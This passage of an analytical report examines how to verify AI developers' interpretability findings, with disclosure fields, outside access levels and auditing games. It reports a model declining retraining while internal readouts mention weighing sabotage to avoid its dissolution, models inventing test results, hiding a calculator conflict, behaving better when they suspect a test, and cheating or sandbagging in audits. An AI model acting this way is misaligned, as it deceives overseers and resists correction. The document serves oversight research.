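A developer can also claim too little. Anthropic's announcement of the June models, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, describes the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Its paragraph on alignment refers readers to the system card but does not mention that Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. It also leaves out what the company found in the model's internals, including the finding about awareness that the card's summary stated too broadly.

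Heavy hedging can also hide a warning. In one audit, an AI investigator asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and promised not to sabotage anything, but the readouts of its internal state included "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness". Anthropic cautions that the model that wrote the readouts may have picked this up from the subject of the conversation, then calls the readouts suggestive of some gap between Mythos 5's internal and external reactions. Both statements are reasonable, but together they give the reader little idea of how worried to be.

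As a control, researchers could have had the model read the same refusal as a character's speech in a story and compared the readouts. If sabotage came up just as often, the topic would be the likely explanation. Adding a caveat takes much less work than running this experiment. But if a developer attaches the same caveat to every readout, readers can't tell which findings the developer has reason to doubt and may start to ignore all of them.

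Readers can miss even an unhedged warning in a long document. The June card originally described safeguards that would limit the model's usefulness for building rival AI systems without making this visible to users. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage the day after release, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and credited another reader, Jonathon Ready, with highlighting it in the 319-page document. Willison later described a "huge outcry" over a policy "tucked away" in the card. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, and the card's list of corrections records the change on 11 June, two days after publication.

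Any reader could understand why that policy mattered, because it concerned the product's behaviour. A serious finding about internals would be harder to spot among dozens of similar readouts, particularly if it resembled something in an earlier card. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that three very similar documents preceded the June card and says it will gloss over what had not changed much. If a problem becomes more frequent or more serious but the developer repeats an old warning in the same words, even the most attentive readers could therefore miss the change.

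## What a checkable entry would contain

Readers would more easily notice that a warning had changed if developers answered the same questions about every finding. Researchers have written several such sets of questions, mostly for scientific papers and behavioural tests.

### Assumptions and rival explanations

Lin and Liu, whose audit found no paper with a section on identification assumptions, propose a disclosure norm for interpretability research, borrowed from economics. It has five parts:

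1. The authors state in the abstract whether they claim a cause or only an association.
2. If they claim a cause, they name the strategy that identifies it, such as activation patching.
3. They number their assumptions and explain why each is plausible and what evidence supports it.
4. For each core assumption, they test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or state what result would count against it.
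5. They discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu apply this to the circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues would have listed three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route by which the model completes the sentence, that patching does not switch on unused routes, and that the gap between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. They would also have tested the first two.

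Part 4 is weaker than it looks, because authors can satisfy it by describing a possible counterexample without looking for one. The norm also covers only causal claims, which is a bigger problem for release documents. Lin and Liu accept that authors can avoid the norm by describing their results without causal language. Anthropic's statement that a model "internally knows it was fabricated" makes no causal claim, so the norm would not apply to it.

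An entry in a release document needs to state first whether its claim concerns presence, effect, a circuit, belief, difference or absence. Hedging shouldn't change that classification. When Joshi and colleagues compared papers' wording with their methods, they treated "may encode" as the same kind of claim as "encodes", only with less confidence. By that rule, "indicates that the model is aware" is a belief claim.

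*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) proposes "mechanism cards" for scientists who use machine learning to explain things like disease or inheritance. McCormick did not design the cards for the internals of AI models, but two of his requirements fill gaps in Lin and Liu's norm. Scientists would state their assumptions about both the measurement and the mechanism, and would report which other mechanisms still fit the data. Each card must also include at least one test that could rule out the proposed mechanism.

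McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel bred hybrid plants with each other, about 9 in 16 of the offspring had round yellow seeds, 3 in 16 round green, 3 in 16 wrinkled yellow and 1 in 16 wrinkled green. Mendel's rules of inheritance predict these shares, but so does a rival theory that treats shape and colour as two weighted coin flips, each giving the common form three times in four. More offspring from the same cross would never distinguish the theories, but crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant does, because Mendel's rules then predict equal shares of all four types, while the coin-flip theory still predicts 9 in 16 round yellow.

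Researchers could not use more readouts of the invented test result from the same session to determine whether the describing model had simply inferred from the missing tools that the result was invented. They would need a different session.

### Who did the work, and with what access

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, want evaluators to report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also want evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. All this could go into an existing system card.

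Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Only seven described the evaluators' access or resources. Three covered how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, mostly for people hired to provide a human comparison. None described what change would make its results obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new use for the system. Because the scores measured openness rather than quality, an evaluator who reported that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, could still get full marks for that item.

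When an AI model does the investigating, the developer would need to name its version so that readers can judge whether it has a conflict of interest. In the September 2026 card, which relies on a Claude-based investigator, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 grades bad conduct more leniently when told that Claude was responsible. The difference is only 0.1 points out of 10, and the investigator may have been another version without this bias.

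### Drug labels and gene-expression data

Prescription drug labels have long had a required entry on mechanism. The FDA (2017), the US medicines regulator, tells companies to summarise what is known about a drug's established mechanism in humans, from the cell receptor to the whole body. If the mechanism is unknown, the label "must contain a statement about the lack of information". eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still includes the heading "Mechanism of action", and a parallel rule there applies the same requirement to an unknown mode of action.

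The label rules also distinguish between not looking for something and looking but not finding it. If a drug's trials included too few people aged 65 and over to tell whether they respond differently, the company has to say so. If the trials included enough of them and showed no difference, the company gives the percentage of participants aged 65 and over and adds that greater sensitivity in some older people "cannot be ruled out". An AI developer could similarly write either "we did not search for hidden goals" or "we searched 2,000 transcripts with a tool that finds 60% of planted goals, and found none".

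But the label's entry on mechanism gives a conclusion without the evidence. This works because the company submits its studies to a regulator that can reject the label's wording. The label is therefore a good precedent for allowing "unknown" as an answer, but not for letting readers check the other answers.

A standard from genetics comes closer to that. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes in one experiment. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that in the early 2000s, scientists began to worry about how many choices affected the interpretation of microarray data and how rarely anyone compared studies. In 2001, a group of them proposed Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME), a list of what others need to know to interpret such an experiment and verify its results. The following year, the society behind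 it persuaded *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require it. *Microarray Data Standards* (Ball, Brazma and colleagues, 2004) argued that researchers must make their data fully available in a form that lets others evaluate the basic conclusions independently.

Brazma (2009), in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, reported that most scientific journals required the standard, the major data archives supported it, and researchers had copied it for many other technologies.

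It is harder to establish whether MIAME improved reuse. *Key Challenges and Opportunities* credits it with making data easier to share and guiding the design of software. *Assessing the quality of annotations in asthma gene expression experiments* reports that one public archive held more than 17,000 experiments and 400,000 samples, which researchers can pool to check whether a result is consistent. But it adds that funders as well as journals required scientists to make their data public, so MIAME can't be the only reason the archive grew. It also describes the archive's annotations as imperfect.

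*NeuroTransDB* reports a similar weakness in another archive. In December 2014, more than a decade after journals began to require MIAME, Alzheimer's studies there typically scored 4 out of 5 for compliance with that standard or its successor. Researchers tended to upload the minimum and describe much of their experiments only in the accompanying papers. The rules seem to have helped make data available, but they did not ensure complete descriptions, even though journals could refuse to publish the papers. Developers publish their own system cards, which no journal can reject, so they have less reason to complete a long form.

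### Ten fields

A minimum entry for one finding could have ten fields:

1. The claim and its kind, with the best rival explanation that the evidence leaves open.
2. The snapshot, and how it differs from the released model.
3. The method, including the layer, the tool, its main assumption, and who or what did the analysis.
4. The data, and the rule for selecting the examples.
5. The result of a null test.
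6. The error rate, for both false alarms and misses.
7. Failed searches, including tools that did not show the effect.
8. Released materials, such as transcripts, code or the trained tool.
9. The date of the entry and of any revision.
10. The change that would make the finding obsolete.

The first field combines the six kinds of claim with McCormick's surviving rivals, and the third includes Lin and Liu's assumptions and the evaluator's identity from Audit Cards. Fields 5 to 7 give readers the information they most often lack when judging a striking example. The importance of each field varies with the claim; an absence claim depends mostly on field 6, and an effect claim mostly on field 5.

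A developer could mark any field "not done", "done, with no clear result" or "withheld". If it withheld material, it could file that material confidentially with a regulator.

### The invented test result as an entry

Anthropic did not write the illustrative entry below, but the facts in it come from the analysis of model internals in the company's September 2026 card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

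| Field | Illustrative entry | Does the published card fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and kind | As the model wrote that one game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, text readouts described the result as invented. Presence claim. Rival explanation: the describing model inferred this from the lack of tools | Partly. Anthropic words it as awareness and gives no rival |
| Snapshot | An early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 | Partly. It does not identify the snapshot or describe later changes |
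| Method | A Claude-based investigator read NLA descriptions, Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. Main assumption: the descriptions reflect the activations and not the describing model's own inferences | Partly. It omits the layer, the version of Claude and the assumption |
| Data and selection | One chat session without tools for running code, from transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning | Partly. It omits the number of transcripts and the rule for choosing this one |
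| Null test | No information | Blank |
| Error rate | No information | Blank |
| Failed searches | No information | Blank |
| Released materials | An excerpt from the session with selected readouts | Partly. It does not include the full transcript, the activations or the trained NLA |
| Date | 1 September 2026 | Filled |
| Change that makes it obsolete | Further training of the snapshot | Blank |

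Anthropic fills one field, partly fills five and leaves four blank. The last row matters because, if further training makes the finding obsolete, the finding was already out of date as a description of the released model when Anthropic published it. Anthropic could have updated it by running the final snapshot on the same text, with the same false sentence at the end, and reading the activations again.

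The null test and the error rate would also need little new work. Anthropic could run the NLA on many sessions in which the model reported real test results and count how often the readouts wrongly described those results as invented. A low count would show that the tool rarely makes this error, but it would not rule out the rival explanation, since a describing model that makes good inferences would also recognise a genuine result.

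The June 2026 card on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that Anthropic can already fill most of these fields. In its work on grader awareness, the company noted the different model version, gave its rule for choosing tokens, and reused its sentences about trains as a null test for steering. Sparse autoencoders had failed to show the awareness, and the company suggested that they might lack the right features or that its way of interpreting features might be inadequate.

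Anthropic also described an experiment it had not run, in which it would steer the model *towards* grader awareness and see whether it exploited loopholes more often. That is close to the possible disproof McCormick asks for. Anthropic did not give an error rate for the readouts, but it found little grader awareness in transcripts from its own everyday use, which limits how many false alarms the readouts could have produced on that kind of text.

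### Whether a form would create false rigour

A completed form can make weak evidence look official. Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives the best reason to worry about this. He tested circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. He varied seven choices in the analysis, taking every setting from a published implementation. He registered 15,840 combinations in advance, and 7,561 of them produced a claim. Fixed rules then turned each circuit into a structured statement of the kind a company might file as technical documentation.

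Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and only 41.1% of combinations led to the most common statement. In a typical pair of circuits, only 4% of the parts that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Mahale crossed every setting with every other, so some of the 7,561 combinations may be ones that no careful researcher would choose. Even so, two competent analysts could complete the same form honestly and contradict each other.

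For circuit claims, the developer should repeat the analysis under several reasonable settings and report how often the claim holds. Instead of "these heads carry out the behaviour", the developer would write "these heads appeared in the circuit under 9 of 20 settings". Readers could then see how much the finding depends on the settings, which they couldn't see from a form based on a single analysis.

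Scoring the entries would make false rigour worse. Lan and colleagues sketch a system that grades claims from A to E. They also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence for each item on a checklist for circuits. Such a tool could detect a missing null test, but it could not verify that the reported result was true. A single grade would also hide which field was weak. An entry with a convincing null test and no released materials might get the same grade as one with released materials and an unconvincing null test, although readers would need to be cautious about them for different reasons.

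A form does not verify anything, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that disclosures are hard to check. But the alternative is usually an ordinary paragraph, which can create false confidence more easily because nothing in it marks what is missing. A specific answer also gives critics something to refute. If a developer reports a false-alarm rate of 2% and an outside tester later measures 30%, the developer has to explain the difference. The tester's result would not contradict a statement that readouts "may confabulate details".

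### Whether a form would freeze an immature science

Interpretability researchers do not yet agree on how to measure their results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that they can describe the circuit for one behaviour in terms of attention heads, learned features or single neurons, with metrics that can't be compared. It also criticises reporting results on selected examples. A rule that required faithfulness scores or sparse autoencoders could commit developers to methods that researchers abandon a year later.

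The ten fields don't require any particular method. Anthropic moved from steering vectors to sparse autoencoders to NLAs within a year and could have filled in the same fields for all three. Lin and Liu similarly answer the objection that their norm is premature by saying that they ask authors only to state assumptions their experiments already depend on. Immature methods are even a reason to record more, because readers who know the layer, the tool and the snapshot can tell which old findings to doubt when researchers discover a flaw in a method.

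A form can still become outdated. About eight years after MIAME was introduced, the society behind it had to propose a new standard as sequencing machines began to replace microarrays. AI methods change faster, so whoever maintains the form would probably need to review it every year and drop any field that developers fill with the same sentence each time.

Completing ten fields for every readout would also take time away from research and could discourage developers from publishing odd or preliminary observations. Oliver (2003), in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, describes how one journal handled this. It made MIAME compulsory but exempted studies that used a microarray only to pick out a few genes, provided the researchers then confirmed those genes by much deeper analysis.

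Developers could treat NLA readouts the same way. A readout that led to a steering experiment would not need its own entry, because the experiment's entry would cover the claim. A readout that nobody followed up could appear with a short label such as "untested observation", as long as the developer did not rely on it in the card's summary or risk assessment. Under that rule, Anthropic would have needed a full entry for the statement in its June summary that Mythos 5 is aware when its actions are transgressive, but not for the readouts about tiredness.

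## How an outsider could test a claim

An outsider could test two things about an entry like the one on the invented test result. In a finding check, they test whether the claim is true of the model it describes, here the snapshot of Mythos 5.1 that wrote the false sentence. In a method check, they test how often the tool is right, for example by running NLAs on many activations and counting the errors.

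Neither check can replace the other. If an NLA's statements about fabrication were right 80% of the time, the statement about the test result could still be among the wrong 20%. A finding can also be correct when the tool behind it is unreliable. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA readouts mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, as if the model took the user for a native speaker. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. Those examples are good support for the explanation, even though NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate.

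Anyone can check a method on an open-weight model. To check a finding about a closed model, a verifier needs access from the developer.

### What each level of access allows

In 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of closed models could do little more than send prompts and read the outputs, which is called black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that this was too little because auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. They called for white-box access and also for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. The explanation for the language switching depended on training data, which an auditor with only the weights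 would not have had.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, and its results show how the system behaves in practice. It is a sensible starting point for testing claims about behaviour, but it leaves most claims about internals untested.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three access levels in January 2026. Each combines access to the model with information about it and time to work:

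- **Level 1:** The evaluator can query the model and its training snapshots, read its written reasoning, switch off safety filters and use a version trained without refusals. The company provides basic information and at least 20 business days.
- **Level 2:** The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, control how it picks tokens and see the probabilities it gives to them. The company describes its own tests in detail.
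- **Level 3:** The evaluator can also read and change activations. The company provides full internal reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data and more than 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Applied to the six kinds of mechanism finding, they allow a verifier to test the following:

| Kind of claim | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
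|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Whether the information is there |
| Effect | Behaviour that the claim predicts | The same, more precisely | Whether changing the activation changes behaviour |
| Circuit | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Faithfulness, completeness and minimality |
| Belief | Whether behaviour fits the belief | The same, more precisely | Whether the state follows the content of the belief and guides choices |
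| Difference | Differences in behaviour | Differences in token probabilities | Internal differences, given both models |
| Absence | Whether the harmful behaviour appears | Whether fine-tuning brings it out | Whether a search with a known detection rate finds the mechanism |

Reading activations without changing them is a useful step between levels 2 and 3. Charnock and colleagues count reading some activations as "grey-box" access, the kind they assign to level 2, but leave it out of that level's list. A verifier with this access could test presence claims and many difference claims, and could search for mechanisms that a developer says are absent. Effect and circuit claims would still need interventions.

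According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so Level 3 was a proposal for future practice.

### The case for deeper access and the security objections

In May 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argued for deeper access to models in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*. Its main concern is that models recognise tests and behave better in them. The evidence includes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages of o3's reasoning in which it suspected a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

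This experiment required editing the model's reasoning, but not its activations. The case for giving outsiders access to activations depends more on Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, which found that unspoken suspicion of a test was several times as common as spoken suspicion. Outsiders have not been able to check that finding, which illustrates well why they need access but also makes the finding weak evidence about models.

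Apollo Research asks companies to give outside evaluators the model's raw reasoning, its activations, fine-tuning access and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company steers its model to make it less likely to suspect a test, Apollo Research wants outsiders to be able to query the model with the same steering. It also wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo Research does this kind of work and would benefit from such a rule, but the argument for equal access doesn't depend on who makes it. If a developer bases a published claim on an NLA and an early snapshot, a verifier needs both to test that claim.

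A steerable endpoint would be much more useful if it accepted the verifier's own vectors. With only the developer's vector, a verifier could confirm that steering changes behaviour but could not test whether a random vector of the same size would also change it.

Giving outsiders access to a model raises serious security concerns. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that activations and gradients (measures of how each number affects the output) could help someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how between them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and long evaluations can delay a release.

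Several safeguards could reduce these risks. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues add on-site work, accounts that expire, activity logs and non-disclosure agreements. Apollo Research suggests isolated environments for the most sensitive work but leaves the technical details to researchers, which offers little reassurance to a company worried about theft. However, verifying most findings about mechanisms requires much less than unlimited access. To check a readout, a verifier might need activations from one layer on a few thousand agreed tokens, and the company could let only that much data leave its servers.

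### Five checks on one finding

The order of the checks matters, as a finding about Opus 4.6 shows. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA readouts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the calculator and then relied on that answer. The readouts also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive.

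A verifier can **rerun the published analysis** by running the developer's code on the same transcript and snapshot, and should get similar readouts. A successful rerun shows that the developer reported the analysis accurately. A failure may only mean that some setting is different. In the experiment where Opus 4.6 chose even numbers for a reward, the result changed with the size of the stated reward and even with small numerical differences in how the computer ran the model. A developer who wants others to repeat the work should record such settings.

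A verifier can check whether a finding holds on new prompts. For example, the verifier can write new sums and rig the calculator to be wrong by 1 in some and by 1,000 in others. If an earlier answer appears in the readouts only for the original sum, the finding describes one transcript, not how the model handles tools. In the work on language switching, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in a prompt and the model still answered in Russian, which made it less likely that the word "vodka" had caused the switch.

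**Predicting behaviour before intervening.** If the model relies on an answer it has already worked out, it should usually report the calculator's result on sums it can't do alone, even when that result is wrong. A verifier could test this with level 1 access. With level 3 access, the verifier could replace the activations that carry the early answer with those from a different sum and predict which number the model will report. In both cases, the verifier should write down the prediction, and what would count as failure, before seeing any results.

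In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), the independent researcher Richards predicted that a geometric property of activations in the small open model Gemma 2 2B would be concentrated around active SAE features. Before looking at the measurements, Richards fixed the analysis, the smallest difference that would matter and the rules for a verdict. The result went the opposite way. Without those rules, it would have been easy to present the reversed result as a discovery that the theory had predicted.

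A written prediction also prevents researchers from choosing the intervention that happens to work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the readouts suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the readout and steered the model as in the experiment on even numbers. The rhyme changed about half the time. When they replaced the whole activation with the edited version, the rhyme never changed. They reported both results, but a verifier who had tried only one intervention would have reached a very different conclusion.

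An outsider could test a claim by applying a second, unrelated method. For the rigged calculator, the researchers used an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the sum, and it outweighed a feature for the calculator's 92. This is useful support because an attribution graph doesn't depend on a language model's description, so a guess by the NLA could not have influenced it. A second NLA would be a poor substitute, since both might produce the same guess. The model could also be asked afterwards whether it had ignored the calculator, but it could draw new conclusions from the transcript or answer dishonestly.

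The verifier runs a **null test** by repeating the analysis on sessions in which the calculator returned 491. If the readouts refer to deception just as often in those sessions, the references are not evidence that the model noticed a conflict.

Rerunning the analysis and writing new prompts take little effort, so a verifier can use them to reject a weak finding before asking for deeper access. The verifier should run the null tests before claiming success, even if the other four checks went well.

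### What published weights and tools make possible

Outsiders can already run all five checks on some open-weight models. Hugging Face's *NLA Models* page offers both halves of trained NLAs for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, and researchers have also used released NLAs for smaller models. For *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a researcher used the NLA for Gemma 3 12B to generate readouts for 40,000 random tokens, half from ordinary text and half from chats. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* found that NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B were fairly robust to irrelevant statements in their early training data, but not to data made up entirely of implausible statements.

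Training an NLA from scratch is harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main training stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Their NLAs also produce about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to apply them to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so even a verifier with full access has to choose which tokens to examine. The NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of the same model, although the researchers did not study this carefully. If that holds, a developer could apply an NLA trained on an early snapshot to the released model instead of training a new one.

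Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for two sizes of Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the chat versions. At four layers of each model, it includes SAEs that differ only in their random seed. A verifier can use these to test whether a feature reappears when an SAE is retrained, without having to retrain one.

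A verifier can also check a method by comparing tools on a common set of tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 200 SAEs and eight measures of their quality, including how well they separate concepts and whether they help to remove knowledge from a model. A high score would make a type of SAE more credible in general, but would not show that the feature labelled as guilt in Mythos Preview has the right label.

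### Auditing games

SAEBench tests how well sparse autoencoders perform set tasks. A release document relies on investigators being able to notice a problem nobody told them about, which is harder. Auditing games test this ability, because the organisers plant a behaviour and can check whether the investigators identify it.

In Anthropic's 2025 game, run by Marks and colleagues, investigators studied the model that exploited known errors in the scoring of its answers and added chocolate to recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how it came to do so. The model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To win, investigators had to discover that the motive behind its odd habits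 was to please reward models. Three of the four human teams succeeded, but they had different access, so this result is not a success rate for any particular tool.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore built AI investigators, which can start afresh every time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won the same game 13% of the time. Investigators tended to fixate on their first idea, but pooling the findings of many raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the investigator, so it might do worse on a new problem.

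Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the target model to test NLAs, with a newer Claude model as the investigator. They trained the NLA on general text that did not include the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators with an NLA but no training data won only 12% to 15% of the time, while those without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

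Two details make the result harder to interpret. The researchers changed the earlier grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, which was reasonable but helped the tool they were testing. The target had also been exposed to documents that named its problem, and some readouts mentioned the Oxford study directly. A model that developed a similar motive without such documents might have no such phrase for an NLA to find.

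In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of targets. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two teaching methods (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) and two kinds of training not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses each time.

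With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or change activations helped only with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have.

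This is evidence against assuming that white-box access automatically improves an audit. It is weaker evidence against the tools, because the investigator sometimes failed to use what the tools revealed. One target model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. An SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. In other cases, the tools helped a lot. For one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations.

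AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses or include innocent models, so it can't show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that did include innocent models. The auditors classified only two of five models correctly and flagged benign ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI investigator did better, finding all three saboteurs among five models and clearing the other two, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

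### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

A developer who reports that a search finds 60% of planted goals wants readers to infer how well it finds goals that nobody planted. That inference is doubtful for several reasons. For one, Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that the narrow training used to plant goals changes a small, easily readable part of a model's activations. A tendency that developed gradually over months of training might be more widely spread and harder to find.

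Natural faults could also be easier to detect than those in the AuditBench models, which researchers trained not to confess. The language switching in Opus 4.6 was obvious to anyone who read the output, but hard to explain.

AuditBench shows how much the training method matters. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Because the rate can more than halve when researchers plant the same behaviour differently, a single rate can't be applied to natural behaviours. The developer should report rates for several planting methods and treat the lowest as the most relevant to a claim that a behaviour is absent.

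Developers could also make games from their own past mistakes. Anthropic knows why early versions of Opus 4.6 switched languages and why one wrote 48 when it had calculated 24. It could give those versions to investigators who don't know the causes. This would test the investigators on faults that arose naturally. Such games would probably still overstate the detection rate, because they could include only problems that someone had already solved.

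### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a verifier draws 60 NLA readouts at random, compares each with the text and finds no error. The true error rate could still be about 5%. If the rate is *e* and the readouts are independent, the probability of finding no errors is:

(1 − *e*)⁶⁰

If the error rate were 4.9%, a sample of 60 readouts would contain no errors about one time in 20, and a higher rate would make an error-free sample less likely. A verifier who finds no errors in 60 readouts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 5%. For an error-free sample of *n* readouts, this limit is approximately 3/*n*, which here gives 3/60 = 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 readouts without an error. A single error among the 60 would raise the 5% limit to nearly 8%.

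The readouts must also be independent. If all 60 came from neighbouring tokens in three transcripts, they might provide little more information than three independent readouts, and three error-free readouts are compatible with an error rate of 63%. Taking one readout from each of 60 transcripts is safer.

The limit applies only to the kind of readout in the sample. A random sample of 60 might contain no statements about fabrication, so a verifier should sample those statements separately to measure their reliability. The verifier must also be able to recognise an error. Anyone can use the transcript to refute a readout that mentions a nonexistent white jacket, but not a statement about what the model represented.

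An outsider can apply the same arithmetic to published controls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of evaluation awareness in 2 of 50 coding transcripts from ordinary use, and took 4% as a rough level of background noise. At 95% confidence, the true rate for such transcripts could be as high as 12%. They then counted ten of 16 evaluations as exceeding 5%, but that threshold looks less secure given this uncertainty. Their rate for ordinary Claude.ai conversations is more reassuring, at below 1%.

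### Whether the tested model is the released one

All these checks lose much of their value if the verifier tests one set of weights and customers use another. This can happen without dishonesty. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

A cryptographic hash can show whether two files are identical. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single weight changes the code. A developer could publish the code for the released weights in the system card, and a verifier with access to the tested file could calculate its code and compare the two. This works well for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

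For a closed model, the verifier would have to trust the developer to calculate the code from the right file. Even a correct code would not show which file the company's servers use to answer customers. Secure enclaves could help with both problems. These are protected parts of a processor that can sign a statement about the program and data they have loaded. A verifier could check that the signed statement contains the published code, and customers could in principle receive the same proof with their answers. A zero-knowledge proof would instead let a company prove mathematically that an output came from weights with a given code, without revealing the weights.

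Neither technique is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues expect that both will need to handle large computations more efficiently and become less burdensome to operate. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

A verifier could send the same prompts to the tested version and the public service and compare the probabilities they give to each token. Large differences would reveal a different model or different settings. Close agreement would be evidence that the public service runs the tested version, but not proof, because two versions can behave alike on ordinary prompts and differ on rare ones, and a dishonest company could recognise the test prompts and send them to the tested version.

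Even proof that the weights match wouldn't show that the public service behaves like the tested version, because the service may add instructions, filters or tools that the tested version lacked. A mismatch doesn't show how much the models differ, because companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if behaviour barely changes. A hash also provides no evidence about how the developer trained the model or whether a mechanism finding is true. But it would let a reader of the September card check immediately whether the snapshot behind the invented test result was the model on sale.

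## Who could do the checking and what the law requires

A reader of the September card needs someone with access to the model to compare hashes or rerun a readout. This verifier needs interpretability skills, the correct snapshot and enough independence to report an unwelcome result. The verifier also needs the right, and preferably the duty, to publish, because otherwise the company could withhold unfavorable results.

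No candidate yet has all four for a closed model. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Skill with internals | Access to a closed model | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team inside the company | High | Full | Low | The company decides |
| The model itself | Uncertain | Whatever the company provides | Low | The company decides |
| Rival company | High | Behaviour only so far | Mixed | By agreement |
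| METR and Apollo Research | Apollo has worked with probes; METR mostly studies behaviour | Early versions, some internal documents | Fairly high | By agreement |
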